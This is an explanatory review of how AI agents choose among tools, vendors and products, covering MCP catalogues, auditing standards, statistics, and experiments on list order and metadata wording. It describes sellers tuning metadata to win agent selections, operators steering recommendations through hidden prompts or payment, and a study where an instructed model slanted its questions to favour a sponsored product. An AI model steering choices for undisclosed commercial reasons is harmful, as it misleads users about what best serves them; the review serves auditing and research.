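# How AI agents choose among tools and vendors, and how that choice is manipulated

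## How an AI agent comes to choose a tool, a vendor or a product

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software by calling outside services, writing and running code, or shopping for a user. On its own, a language model only produces text and has no information beyond its training data. To get a live weather report or book a hotel, it needs a tool, meaning an outside service or function that it can call. Several companies often offer tools that do the same job. Increasingly, the model chooses among them, and the user may never learn what the alternatives were.

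AI agents favour some tools and vendors over others in ways that quality does not obviously explain. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu et al., 2025) tested seven language models on sets of interchangeable services and found that every model favoured some services over others, in some cases because a service appeared earlier in the list. Sellers who understand these biases can exploit them, and a company that builds an agent may also sell services that compete with the agent's other options.

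OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the world market for AI agents in May 2026, so their design decisions already reach most users of agents. That figure comes from the research firm Sensor Tower and appears in the French competition authority's opinion on AI agents, the Autorité de la concurrence's *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026). The authority counts chat assistants as agents, so the figure covers far more than software that acts alone. Online shops in France still get less than 5% of their traffic from agents. The opinion's English summary, *AI agents*, projects that this share could reach 20 to 25% by 2030.

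### From catalogue to call

To answer a question such as "What is the weather in Paris?", an agent first needs a catalogue of tools. It often gets one through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for describing tools and connecting them to agents. Each provider runs a server that lists its tools, and the AI application connects to that server through a client. Anthropic developed MCP and moved it to a foundation within the Linux Foundation in late 2025. Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active servers at the end of that year. By July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers were downloading the protocol's software kits more than 400 million times a month, a fourfold rise within the year.

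The Model Context Protocol's specification, *Tools* (2026), uses a weather service as its standard example. The tool's entry has a name (get_weather), a one-line description of what it does, and a parameter list with one required field for a city or zip code. The provider writes all three, which make up the tool's metadata. Before the first call, the model usually has only this metadata and whatever its training data contained about the provider, so it has no record of accuracy, speed or downtime unless somebody has put one into the text.

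Large catalogues hold hundreds or thousands of tools, too many for a model to read at every request. A search step called a retriever narrows them to those whose metadata resemble the request. Some retrievers match words, while others compare meanings by converting the request and each description into lists of numbers and measuring how close they are. Anthropic's documentation page *Tool search tool* describes a retriever for its Claude models. The model writes either a text pattern such as "weather" or a short query in plain language. The software checks it against tool names, descriptions and parameters and returns up to five tools by default, though the model can ask for more. Anthropic says the step is useful because definitions from a typical set of five servers take up about 55,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), and because Claude gets worse at picking the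 right tool when it has more than 30 to 50 to choose from. If ten weather services match, a default search leaves out at least five of them before the model compares any.

In OpenAI's version, by contrast, the model starts with the names and descriptions of everything searchable and uses them to decide which full definitions to load, according to OpenAI's *Tool search*. If a provider has grouped its functions, the model at first sees only the group's name and description. It may therefore pass over an excellent, well-described weather function because the group's description is vague.

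Next the software copies the shortlisted metadata, in some order, into the model's context, the text that the model processes before it produces an answer. Under the Model Context Protocol, each server should return its tools in the same order every time so that applications can reuse earlier computation. Rival providers usually run separate servers, so the application that merges their lists determines whose tools come first. If that application also uses a fixed order, the same provider comes first in every request, and any advantage of coming first accumulates for that provider instead of averaging out.

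The model then produces a call containing the name of one tool and the argument "Paris". The client sends it to the provider's server, the server returns the temperature and sky conditions, and the model turns these into a sentence for the user. A provider that charges per request is paid for the call even if a rival would have given a better forecast. The specification recommends that a person should always be able to refuse a call. This is a useful protection against harmful actions but a weak one against poor selection, since a user who approves a weather lookup has no particular reason to ask whether four other services were faster.

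### The wrapper

Users interact with a model through a wrapper, the software that turns it into a product. The wrapper includes a system prompt (standing instructions that the user normally does not see), built-in skills and a tool list. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examined the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that their wrappers varied a great deal. The model could call anywhere from 0 to 37 tools, and the control logic ranged from a fixed sequence of steps to an elaborate tree search. Rombaut points out that when two agents differ in both model and wrapper, comparing their behaviour cannot show which of the two caused a difference. Likewise, a finding about how a bare model chooses tools may not hold for a product that contains it.

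The Model Context Protocol (MCP) leaves it to the application to decide how to use its model and manage the context. In practice, the application can determine much of the choice among tools before the model takes part. GitHub gives users of its command-line coding agent a setting that keeps one server's tools permanently in the list, while other tools must be found by search. Anthropic offers a similar option for single tools, and OpenAI lets an application run the search itself and return whichever tools it selects. All of these have ordinary engineering uses, such as avoiding repeated searches for a tool that every task needs. They also allow a favoured tool to reach the model without competing against others in a search.

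### Where outside influences enter

Training data influence the choice first, before the user asks for anything. Blankenstein and colleagues gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, extra training on about 3.5 million tokens full of one provider's metadata for a language-identification service. The service's selection share, the fraction of runs in which the model chose it, rose from 0.6% to 12.2% after a third of the training and was 12.8% at the end. Exposure alone can therefore create a preference, but in this test the effect levelled off early and the service never became dominant.

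The wording of a tool's metadata affects the choice twice, first in the retriever and again when the model compares the shortlisted tools. Anthropic advises developers to use keywords that match how users describe their tasks. This is good practice for making a tool easy to find, and also the obvious place for a seller to start trying to influence the choice. List order matters only once the metadata are in the model's context. An instruction in the wrapper, such as one to prefer a partner's weather service, affects the final choice directly, and inspecting the tools' metadata will not reveal it.

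A vendor could pay for admission to the catalogue, a permanent place in the tool list, a line in the system prompt, or an advertisement that appears beside an answer without changing it. According to the Autorité de la concurrence, OpenAI has tested advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States since January 2026, Perplexity abandoned its own tests for fear of losing users' trust, and Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it intended to keep Claude free of advertisements. Establishing that payment changes what an agent recommends requires an experiment that varies the payment and keeps the options the same, because advertisements can appear without affecting the recommendation.

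### Tools, vendors and products

In the weather request, the model chooses from a list of options at run time. The options are in its context, where a tester can reorder or reword them, and the model makes a new choice at the next request.

A coding agent often chooses a vendor without being given a list of options. Products such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex read and edit a developer's files, and when the developer asks for a database or a way to take payments, the agent may write one company's service into the program. The choice set (the options the agent considers) then consists largely of what the model retains from training, plus anything the wrapper or the existing code introduces, so nobody can shuffle it as they could a written list. The choice also lasts, because everyone who later uses the program sends business to the same vendor, and replacing a vendor in finished software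 takes work. This is why it matters whether coding agents favour services from the companies that built them.

An agent that shops also has to account for prices, stock and the buyer's tastes. As of July 2026, according to the Autorité de la concurrence, agents in France searched the web, recommended products and then sent the user to the merchant's site to pay; in the United States, companies such as American Express had begun to build tools for purchases that an agent completes alone. The authority separates assistants that stay inside one shop, such as Amazon's Rufus, from general agents that can look across many. A general agent's choice depends heavily on which shops it can read. Mirakl estimates that fewer than 1% of product pages in France would let an agent recommend a product reliably, though the company sells a remedy for this problem.

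Two competing standards are meant to close that gap, and they admit merchants differently. Under Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, a shop publishes a file listing what it offers and which payments it takes. Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, a merchant applies to join, then submits its catalogue at regular intervals. Whoever runs the application process can influence which merchants an agent can choose from, before any are ranked.

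Evidence from one of these settings may not apply to another. The effect of list position is easy to test in a tool menu, but list position has no direct counterpart when a model writes a vendor's name from memory. Price may decide a purchase, but the weather tool's metadata don't include a price.

### What each party wants

The user wants the task done well at a fair price, and usually cannot check whether another choice would have been better. The seller wants its tool called or its product bought. Blankenstein and colleagues tested a set of geocoding services, which turn addresses into coordinates, and found that models chose some up to ten times as often as others with the same function. If the services charged per request, that would mean up to ten times the revenue. The total amount at stake is hard to estimate. The same researchers multiply the 9 billion monthly requests on RapidAPI,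 a large marketplace for such services, by the lowest price the marketplace recommends, and get $270,000 a month. This is a modest lower bound, and they do not know how much of the traffic comes from agents.

The agent's developer wants users to stay, and may have its own products to promote. The French authority notes that Microsoft builds its Copilot assistant into Office, Google builds Gemini into Android, and Meta puts its assistant in WhatsApp. Integration can be convenient for users, but it also gives a company a reason to steer them towards its other products. The authority lists this as a risk to watch, without finding that any company has done it. It calls the practice self-preferencing, which means that a company favours its own products where it also ranks or selects those of rivals. The operator, the business that deploys the agent and writes its instructions, may earn commissions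 or advertising income from what the agent recommends. OpenAI is both developer and operator of ChatGPT, while a travel company that builds a booking assistant on someone else's model is only an operator.

A marketplace depends on the confidence of both sides. Blankenstein and colleagues argue that if traffic depends on chance differences in phrasing, developers will stop using marketplaces and hard-code a single service instead. That would remove the bias at the moment of selection, but only because the agent would no longer choose.

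### Good grounds, bias and manipulation

An agent that sends most of its weather requests to one provider may do so for a reason its user would accept. The service may be more accurate, or the model may make fewer mistakes in calling it. Blankenstein and colleagues found a likely example of the second reason when they had software pick a suitable service at random instead of letting the model choose. One weather service still received less than its share, and they suspect that the model had trouble using it even when it was shown no alternative.

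They use the word bias only for a systematic tendency to favour services for reasons unrelated to their relevance or usefulness for the task. This can happen without anyone planning it, since a model may favour a provider because its description is slightly more apt or because it appeared more often in the training data. Manipulation requires intent, as when a seller words its metadata so that agents will choose its tool for reasons other than merit, or an operator accepts money to steer the recommendation.

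A tool description that repeats the words "current weather" and "forecast" could come from a careful engineer following Anthropic's advice or from a seller who has tested twenty versions against a popular model. A model may likewise choose its developer's own service because the company's documentation appeared often in the training data, or because someone wrote a preference into the system prompt. Selection shares alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart. An auditor also needs to know how well the other options would have served the user and, before alleging manipulation, who changed what the model saw and why.

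## Setting a standard for an unbiased choice

Before calling an agent's choices biased, an auditor has to define what unbiased choices would be. Researchers have used four standards: equal shares among equivalent tools, the choices of models whose developers have no stake in the options, the option with the best measured quality and price, and the user's stated preference. Whether the same choices count as biased can depend on which standard is used.

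### Equal shares among equivalent tools

Suppose that an agent can choose among K tools that all do the task. If nothing distinguishes them, an unbiased agent should choose each in 1/K of its runs. Blankenstein and colleagues measure the departure from this with the total variation distance, the share of choices that would have to move to make the shares equal:

D = ½ Σ |pᵢ − 1/K|

Here pᵢ is the selection share of tool i, and the sum covers all K tools. The sum counts every misplaced choice twice, once at the tool chosen too often and once at the tool chosen too rarely, so the formula halves it. If an agent chooses five tools in 60, 10, 10, 10 and 10% of runs, one tool is 40 points above its equal share of 20% and the other four are each 10 points below. The gaps total 80 points, so the distance is half of that, or 0.40. An agent that always chose the same tool would score 0.80, the maximum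 for five tools. With two tools the maximum is 0.50, so scores from lists of different lengths are not directly comparable.

The same formula works for list positions if pᵢ is the share of runs in which the agent chose whatever was in position i. Auditors should report the two distances separately. Blankenstein and colleagues also average them, but the average can hide which bias an agent has. If every tool appears equally often in every position, an agent that always picks the same provider scores 0.80 for providers and 0 for positions, while one that always picks the top of the list scores 0 for providers and 0.80 for positions. Both average 0.40, although shuffling the list would fix only the second agent's bias.

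Equal shares are hard to dispute as a standard for list positions, because moving a tool up a list does not make it better. For providers, the standard needs no quality data and no other model for comparison, but it depends on the tools being equivalent. Blankenstein and colleagues grouped tools with similar metadata, had GPT-4 remove any that could not do the same task, and checked the groups by hand. These steps show that the providers describe the same task, but not that their services perform it equally well.

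Tools that offer the same service often do not work equally well. *MCP-Flow* (2025) reports a small test in which GPT-4o tried 13 requests on each of six weather servers. Success rates ranged from 23.1% to 84.6%, and the most heavily used server, which covers only the United States, had a rate of 38.5%. An agent that divided these requests equally among the six servers would have got a valid answer about 58% of the time, compared with 85% if it had always used the best one.

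Some tools do not work at all. *StableToolBench* (2024) found that only 44.4% of calls succeeded in ToolBench, the catalogue from which Blankenstein and colleagues later drew their tools. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, tried once to connect to each of 400 randomly chosen, locally run servers, without passwords or keys. Only 48.8% completed the connection, and 37.5% never started. In a hand-picked sample, 66.7% connected. A test built on well-known servers can therefore make equal shares look more reasonable than they would be across the whole registry.

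*From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) defines equivalence more strictly, requiring two tools to run the same implementation and differ in their descriptions. An auditor can meet this definition by listing one weather service five times under different names and descriptions. Any preference must then come from the metadata or the position. However, the auditor cannot use this test to establish whether the tools an agent favours in a real catalogue deserve to be chosen as often as they are.

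### The choices of unaffiliated models

Equal shares are a poor standard where one company leads its market. A coding agent may choose Amazon's cloud because it is popular and well documented, whoever developed the agent. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, therefore compare each model with controls whose developers have no known ties to the services in the test. They call the difference vertical integration bias (VIB), and calculate it over a set of tasks:

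VIB = Σₛ wₛ (aₛ − cₛ)

For each task s, aₛ is the rate at which the model chooses its own developer's services, cₛ is the average rate at which the controls choose those services, and wₛ is the task's share of the model's outputs. Suppose a model picks its developer's cloud in 55% of runs, and three controls pick it in 20%, 30% and 25%. The controls average 25%, so VIB is +30 percentage points.

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that would lead any model to the same vendor, such as popularity or good documentation. But the result depends on the controls. The model above would score +35 with only the 20% control and +25 with only the 30% control. Catal and colleagues recalculated their scores for all seven combinations of their three controls, which came from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI. Every significant positive score stayed positive, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's score ranged from −10.0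 to +4.8.

Controls may also share the bias. If shared training data raised every model's use of one cloud by 10 points, the VIB would not include those 10 points. That suits an auditor who wants to measure only the effect of ownership, but it would hide a real disadvantage for rival vendors.

Some evidence suggests that models from different companies make similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different developers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and suggests that overlapping training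 data is one cause.

Researchers dispute how much of this agreement is excessive. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) point out that two unrelated models will agree often if both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong. When they allowed for difficulty, much of the apparent excess disappeared. But they also found that if all the models in a sample are alike, this correction can wrongly attribute a shared quirk to question difficulty. None of these studies looked at tool choice, but Blankenstein and colleagues did. Most of their models favoured the same services, which is the more direct reason to doubt that controls are neutral.

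Controls should also be similar in ability to the model under test, because a lack of ability can look like bias. For example, AI judges, which are models that grade other models' work, often seem to favour their own answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) took questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior, and measured how often the judge voted for another model's equally poor answer. Self-preference was substantially lower against that baseline. Some of the apparent favouritism was probably difficulty in telling good answers from bad. Similarly, a weak coding model might choose its developer's cloud because it lacks the knowledge to use any other service.

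### The best option on quality and price

A model may also choose its developer's service because that service is better. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), another study of AI judges, calls a model's preference for its own answer legitimate when independent judges share it, and illegitimate when they prefer the rival's answer. An auditor has to measure the quality of tools or products to make the same distinction for them.

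An unbiased choice is easy to define when one option is plainly best. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop called ACES for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) and gave agents sets of products that were identical except that one was cheaper or had a higher rating. Buying any other product counted as a failure.

Most purchases involve trade-offs, and for these Allouah and colleagues use a conditional logit model. It is a statistical method that estimates how much each attribute raises or lowers the odds that the agent chooses an option. Each option j gets a score:

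Vⱼ = b₁x₁ⱼ + b₂x₂ⱼ + … + θⱼ

The x's are attributes such as price, rating and place on the page, and the b's are the weights to be estimated. The last term, θⱼ, is a product fixed effect, which absorbs everything that stays the same about a product, such as its brand. The probability that the agent chooses option j is then:

P(j) = exp(Vⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Vₖ)

where the sum covers all the options on the page. Because of the exponential, raising an attribute by one unit multiplies the option's odds by exp(b). Suppose that the weight on being in the top row is 1.0. Moving a product there from the bottom row multiplies its odds by about 2.7, so a product with a 10% chance of selection rises to about 23%. If the weight on the logarithm of price is −2, doubling the price divides the odds by four. Combining the two weights gives the value of the top row in money: a seller there could charge about 65%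 more and still be chosen as often as from the bottom row.

In a real shop, good products tend to be near the top, so it is hard to tell from past sales whether position or quality drove a purchase. Allouah and colleagues shuffled the positions, assigned labels such as "Sponsored" at random, and randomly altered prices, ratings and review counts. The weights therefore measure the causal effect of each attribute on the agent's choice.

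The weights estimated by a conditional logit model only describe how the agent chooses, so the auditor has to decide which attributes ought to count. Position should have no weight when all else is equal, but how much a higher rating is worth depends on the buyer. The model also assumes that adding a third option leaves the relative odds of the first two unchanged, which is doubtful if the new option is nearly identical to one of them.

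For tools, the larger difficulty is missing data. *MCP-Flow* warns that a tool's description may not reflect its quality or reliability, so an auditor may have to call every tool many times to find out which is best.

### The user's stated preference

*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) writes the buyer's wishes into each request, so the researchers don't have to decide what a feature is worth. A request may set hard requirements, such as a laptop under $1,000, and comparative preferences, such as the lowest weight. In each task, exactly one product meets every requirement and is best on every preference. The optimal purchase rate, R, is the share of runs in which the agent buys that product. A separate graded score gives a finer measure than right or wrong.

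Each request runs in two versions of the same shop. One is neutral, and the other uses common sales devices such as sponsored placement and costs that appear late. The products, their prices and the right answer stay the same, so the difference R(neutral) − R(steered) measures how far the shop's presentation leads the agent away from what the user asked for. Across five model families, R fell from 78.6% in the neutral shop to 17.3% in the steered one, a difference of 61.3 points. Without the neutral version, an auditor could not have told whether the low R came from steering or from the agent's inability to shop.

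A developer's existing code can also show which service they prefer. *The Invisible Hand* (2025) gives models programs to debug, translate or extend, and measures how often they replace the service the program already uses, a rate it calls the modification ratio.

This standard is the closest to what the user wants, but real requests are rarely so complete. When no product is best on everything, the agent has to weigh the user's preferences against each other, and it may do so arbitrarily. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-Sol two preferences without ranking them and varied only which came first. Of the products it had inspected, the agent bought the one that was best on the first-named preference in 45 of 50 runs with one order and 41 of 50 with the other. An auditor who tests only one order could mistake this order effect for a bias towards a product.

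The assistant's questions can also influence what the user says. In a small simulation in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026), a language model asked a simulated shopper one question. The same model then recommended one of two products in a separate session that did not reveal which was sponsored. When the model was instructed to ask about the sponsored product's main strength and leave out its rival's, the sponsored product's share of recommendations rose from 40% to 70%. Telling the model only that the platform would benefit did not change the share. An AI judge checked 20 of the recommendations that followed slanted questions and found all of them consistent with the shopper's answer. Yet in five of the 20, the other product would have suited the shopper's full preferences clearly better. An auditor who uses the stated preference as the standard therefore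 needs to see the whole conversation, including the assistant's questions.

Some users have no settled preferences. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that agents should help people construct their preferences, not just elicit them. This may well help users, but it leaves the auditor with no preference fixed before the conversation against which to judge the agent's choice.

### One set of choices, four verdicts

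Suppose again that an agent choosing among five weather tools picks A in 60% of runs and B, C, D and E in 10% each, and that A belongs to the agent's developer. All the facts in this table could be true at once.

| Standard | What else the auditor knows | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | All five tools can answer the request | Distance of 0.40 | Chooses A too often |
| Unaffiliated models | Three controls choose A in 55, 60 and 65% of runs | VIB of 0 | No sign of favouring the developer |
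| Quality and price | A is the most reliable, and all five cost the same | Best tool in 60% of runs | Chooses A too seldom |
| Stated preference | The user wants a service that stores no location data, and only B qualifies | Right tool in 10% of runs | Fails the user |

The standards also give different results on real data. In the tests by Catal and colleagues, IBM's Granite 4.0 H Small chose IBM services in only 3.2% of its direct outputs, far below an equal share. But the controls hardly ever chose them, so the model still had a small but statistically significant VIB of +2.9 points. Across the study's ten affiliated models, VIB had practically no correlation with the Gini index, which measures how heavily choices concentrate on a few providers. An auditor who wants to know whether a company's model favours the company's services should compare it with unaffiliated models. Judging whether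 users are worse off as a result requires quality data or a stated preference.

### Separating a preference from list order and chance

If the same tool always comes first, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent favours the tool or the position. The auditor can separate the two by rotating the list, running the request with the order ABCDE, then BCDEA, and so on until each tool has been in each position once. B still follows A in four of the five lists, so any effect of neighbouring tools remains. Fully random orders break up these pairs but need more runs to balance the positions. Blankenstein and colleagues tried both on GPT-3.5, and no tool's share of the choices differed between the two methods by more than about ten percentage points.

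The number of runs should be a multiple of the number of options, so that each option appears equally often in each position. Catal and colleagues rotate their lists by one place in each of five runs, but their messaging task lists six options, so every option misses one position. The comparison between models is still fair because every model gets the same list orders. When a coding agent names a vendor from memory, there is no list to rotate, so the auditor can only vary the wording of the task.

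Models generate text partly at random, so the same request can lead to different tools. With few runs, this randomness looks like bias. An agent that chose among five tools by chance would show an average total variation distance from an even split of about 0.17 after 20 runs, and about 0.04 after 500. The runs also need to use the same version of the model. Blankenstein and colleagues noticed unusually large variation in DeepSeek's choices and found that the company had silently updated the model between runs, so they collected the results again.

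A confidence interval gives the range of values that are reasonably compatible with the data. The best weather server in *MCP-Flow* succeeded on 11 of 13 requests, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 58 to 96%. For more complicated scores, Catal and colleagues use a bootstrap. They draw new samples from their results 10,000 times, recalculate VIB each time, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the values. They keep all five answers to a prompt together because five answers to one prompt are weaker evidence than answers to five different prompts, and treating them as independent would usually make the interval too narrow.

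Testing more models makes a false alarm more likely. If ten models are unbiased and an auditor runs an independent test on each at the usual 5% level, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will look biased. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which Catal and colleagues use, limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the reported findings. The auditor ranks the p-values (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no bias) from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.005, the next with 0.010, and so on up to 0.050 for the tenth. Every result up to the last one that falls within its limit counts as a finding. If the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.030 and 0.040, and the rest are above 0.05, only the first three count as findings.

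An auditor who tries all four standards on the same data and reports only the worst score will produce false alarms in the same way, and correcting for the number of models does not account for this. The auditor should therefore choose the standard before seeing the results.

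## Measuring the effects of list position and wording on tool choice

Tool menus are easy to experiment on because a researcher can move a tool up the list or reword its description, then count how many choices change. Blankenstein and colleagues at Oxford University and Microsoft did both in *BiasBusters*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Other researchers have since run similar experiments on newer models.

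### The BiasBusters audit

The team took its tools from RapidAPI and sorted them into ten groups of five equivalent services, including groups for weather forecasts, geocoding and identifying the language of a text. GPT-4 wrote 100 requests for each group, with realistic details such as a city or a web address. If its requests kept favouring one provider, for example by mentioning a feature that only that provider had, the team gave GPT-4 neutral templates to fill in instead. The team then read all 1,000 requests to remove any that still favoured a provider.

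Every model received every request five times, once for each rotation of the list. Each time, the model wrote brief reasoning and then called at most one tool. This produced 500 choices per group and 5,000 per model. The team ran the whole test three times.

The table shows how far each model's choices were from equal shares, as a total variation distance averaged over the ten groups. The maximum is 0.80, and a model that chose at random would score about 0.04.

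| Model | Distance across providers | Distance across positions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.249 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 | 0.328 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 | 0.334 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 | 0.335 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 | 0.377 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 | 0.377 |

A model would get DeepSeek's position score of 0.50 if it chose the first tool in 70% of runs and each of the others in 7.5%. GPT-4.1 mini has the same average as DeepSeek, but its choices depend more on the provider and less on the tool's position in the list, so shuffling the list would correct less of its bias. All seven models came out in 2025 or earlier, so they are old by now.

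Position mattered most in groups where no provider dominated. In geocoding, every model chose one service most of the time, so list order had little effect. In language identification, the providers' shares were more even and list order had a larger effect. Some of this pattern follows from how the position effect is measured, since a model that always picks the same service scores zero. But it is also consistent with models using list order as a tie-breaker, which later experiments tested more directly.

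### Why models favoured some services

To find what the popular services had in common, the team first recorded seven features of each of the 50 services: two measures of how closely the requests resembled the provider's descriptions, the age of the service, the length and readability of its text, the number of parameters, and the number of promotional words. Similarity between request and description was the best predictor. Its correlation with selection share was 0.41 for Qwen3 and 0.33 for Gemini, but only 0.11 for GPT-4.1 mini. Promotional words had little to do with the choice.

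All seven features together explained only 14% of the variation in selection shares for GPT-4.1 mini and 39% for ToolLLaMA, the lowest and highest figures among the models. Even these figures overstate how much the features explain, because a regression always fits some of the noise. Seven irrelevant features would on average explain about 14% of the variation among 50 services. The correlations are also weak evidence. Only two of the 21 reported correlations, which cover seven features and three models, have p-values below 0.05, and neither would survive the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

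The team got stronger evidence by changing the metadata and measuring how far the choices moved. When they replaced all descriptions, including those of the parameters, with random characters, 45% of Gemini's choices moved to a different service. Scrambling only the description of the most popular service in each group moved 42%, and swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular services moved 34%. Changing only names had smaller and more erratic effects, and scrambling only the parameters' descriptions had the smallest effect. GPT-3.5 reacted similarly but less strongly. The changes moved 23% of its choices on average, compared with 31% of Gemini's.

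The swap is the most relevant test for real markets because it leaves every description readable, whereas a model has good reason to avoid a tool whose description is gibberish. The swap's effect varied greatly between groups. In one group the two services traded places, in another the least popular service gained a little while the shares of uninvolved services changed, and in a third almost nothing happened. A provider therefore cannot count on a rival's successful wording to work for its own tool.

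Removing the meaning from the metadata did not make Gemini's choices more equal. With descriptions scrambled, their distance from equal shares was about 0.42, compared with 0.37 in the main test. The team could not identify what the remaining preferences were based on.

Training data are one possible source of a model's preference for particular tools. In one experiment, a language-identification service's share rose from 0.6% to 12.8% after the model was trained on thousands of short documents about the service, though this was still below an equal share of 20%. Gemini wrote the documents, which included blog notes, release notes and troubleshooting checklists. The team compared the trained model only with the original. A second model trained on the same amount of unrelated text would have shown how much of the change came from further training in general.

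Models also tend to name the same tool repeatedly when they have no list to choose from. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) removed the tool list from 300 requests and asked six open models ten times each which tool they would call. On average, a model gave its most frequent answer in 61 to 78% of attempts. These preferences must come from training, since the models had no metadata to read.

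### Do newer models still do this?

*Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus in August and September 2026. Each model chose among two, three or five tools that differed in only one part of their metadata. When two tools for placing an order differed only in their names, all five models chose whichever was listed first in 92 to 100% of runs.

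The parameter list had the largest effect of any part of the metadata, and it varies a lot in practice. Li and colleagues found 78 different sets of parameters among 169 tools called send_email in public registries. In one test, they offered models two email tools that were identical except that one called the recipient field "to" and the other called it "recipient_id". The models chose the recipient_id tool in only 1 to 10% of runs. When that field was called "receiver" instead, the models chose the tool in 35 to 51% of runs. Models also tended to prefer tools that list their parameters separately over tools that bundle them into a single object. When asked to file a report in a software project, they chose a tool with separate parameters in at least 93% of runs, even when only one of the three tools had them.

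This seems to contradict *BiasBusters*, where scrambling the parameters' descriptions had little effect. But *BiasBusters* left the parameters' names and structure intact, and the newer study changed both. Gemini may also have relied on those readable names when the rest of the metadata was gibberish.

A preference for certain parameters is not always a bias. The name recipient_id suggests an account number rather than an email address, and the models mostly stopped avoiding it once both tools explained the field in the same words. Some parameter lists are also harder for models to use. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) rewrote the same functions in up to 32 equivalent forms and measured how often models completed a fixed set of tasks. For GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, both 2026 models, the success rate varied by 32 points depending on the form. A model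 that avoids a parameter list it finds hard to use may therefore make fewer mistakes, which is good for the user. Li and colleagues did not run any of the tools, and Liu and colleagues did not let models choose between forms, so it is still unclear whether models prefer the forms they handle best.

Agents also tend to choose tools with fuller descriptions. Li and colleagues found that explaining the parameters in the description clearly helped a tool in 21 of 30 combinations of model and task, and clearly hurt it in none. In the email task, however, the benefit depended on the rival tools' descriptions. Gemini favoured whichever description only one tool in three had, whether it was the fuller or the shorter one.

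*From Docs to Descriptions* tested real servers in ten groups of five, though only with the older GPT-4o mini. In each group, the researchers rewrote one server's description to be accurate and complete and left the other four unchanged. The rewritten server received 72% of choices, where an even split would have given it 20%. Its share was larger for vague requests (78%) than for detailed ones (68%). These results measure the advantage of being the only well-documented option, which would probably shrink if the other four providers improved their descriptions too.

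Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, added a single checkable fact, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, to a tool's description. This raised the tool's share by 28 points for GPT-5.4 nano and 40 points for GPT-5.4 mini. Several phrases of empty praise raised it at least as much.

Wang's results also support the idea that list order acts as a tie-breaker. When two listings were identical, both GPT-5.4 models chose the first in about 86% of runs, so moving a tool from second place to first raised its share by 72 points. When the listings described equivalent tools in slightly different words, the same move raised its share by 47 points for nano and 78 for mini. List order sometimes still affected the choice when one tool had a numerical shortfall, such as a limit of 5 search results for a task that needs 15. But when one tool did not cover the request at all, such as a forecast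 limited to the United States for a request about Nairobi, changing the order did not change its share.

Li and colleagues found the same with a request to copy a second person into an email. Only one of the two tools had a field for this, and all five models chose that tool in every valid run, even when it was listed second. When the request didn't include a copy, they chose the first tool in 81 to 100% of runs. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) tested longer lists, with 15 tools in five different orders. When only one tool was correct, models with at least four billion parameters chose it almost every time, wherever it was in the list.

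Position bias between equivalent tools does not seem to have shrunk since 2025. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 pairs of identical tools. It used the first correctly in 80% of cases and the second in 14%, which is close to Wang's result for the GPT-5.4 models. The comparison is rough because GPT-4.1 was allowed to call both tools. The 2026 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in these tests were smaller versions, not flagships, and Li and colleagues switched off extended reasoning or set it to a minimum. A flagship model that reasons at length before choosing might behave differently.

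The direction of the bias can also change. In Wang's exploratory tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first of two identical listings in only 21% of runs. In Li and colleagues' order-placing task, the same model chose the first tool every time unless the parameters differed. The cause could be the different tasks, the different settings, or the fact that Wang required the model to call a tool while Li and colleagues did not. An auditor who finds that a model favours the top of the list in one task should not assume that it will do so in another.

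### Model size and instructions

In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein and colleagues compared versions of Qwen3 from 1.7 to 235 billion parameters and found less bias in the larger ones, with a marked drop at 32 billion. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, found a similar trend in 18 models that read both text and images. They presented each question in up to six orders, for example by shuffling the answer options or the documents, and checked whether the answer ever changed. The answer changed for 62% of questions with the smallest model, Qwen3.5-VL 0.8B, and for 13% with the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

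*Hallucination Escape* found the opposite pattern when models were given no tool list. The larger model in each family repeated its most common choice more often. Llama's 70-billion-parameter version did so in 75% of attempts, compared with 69% for the 8-billion version.

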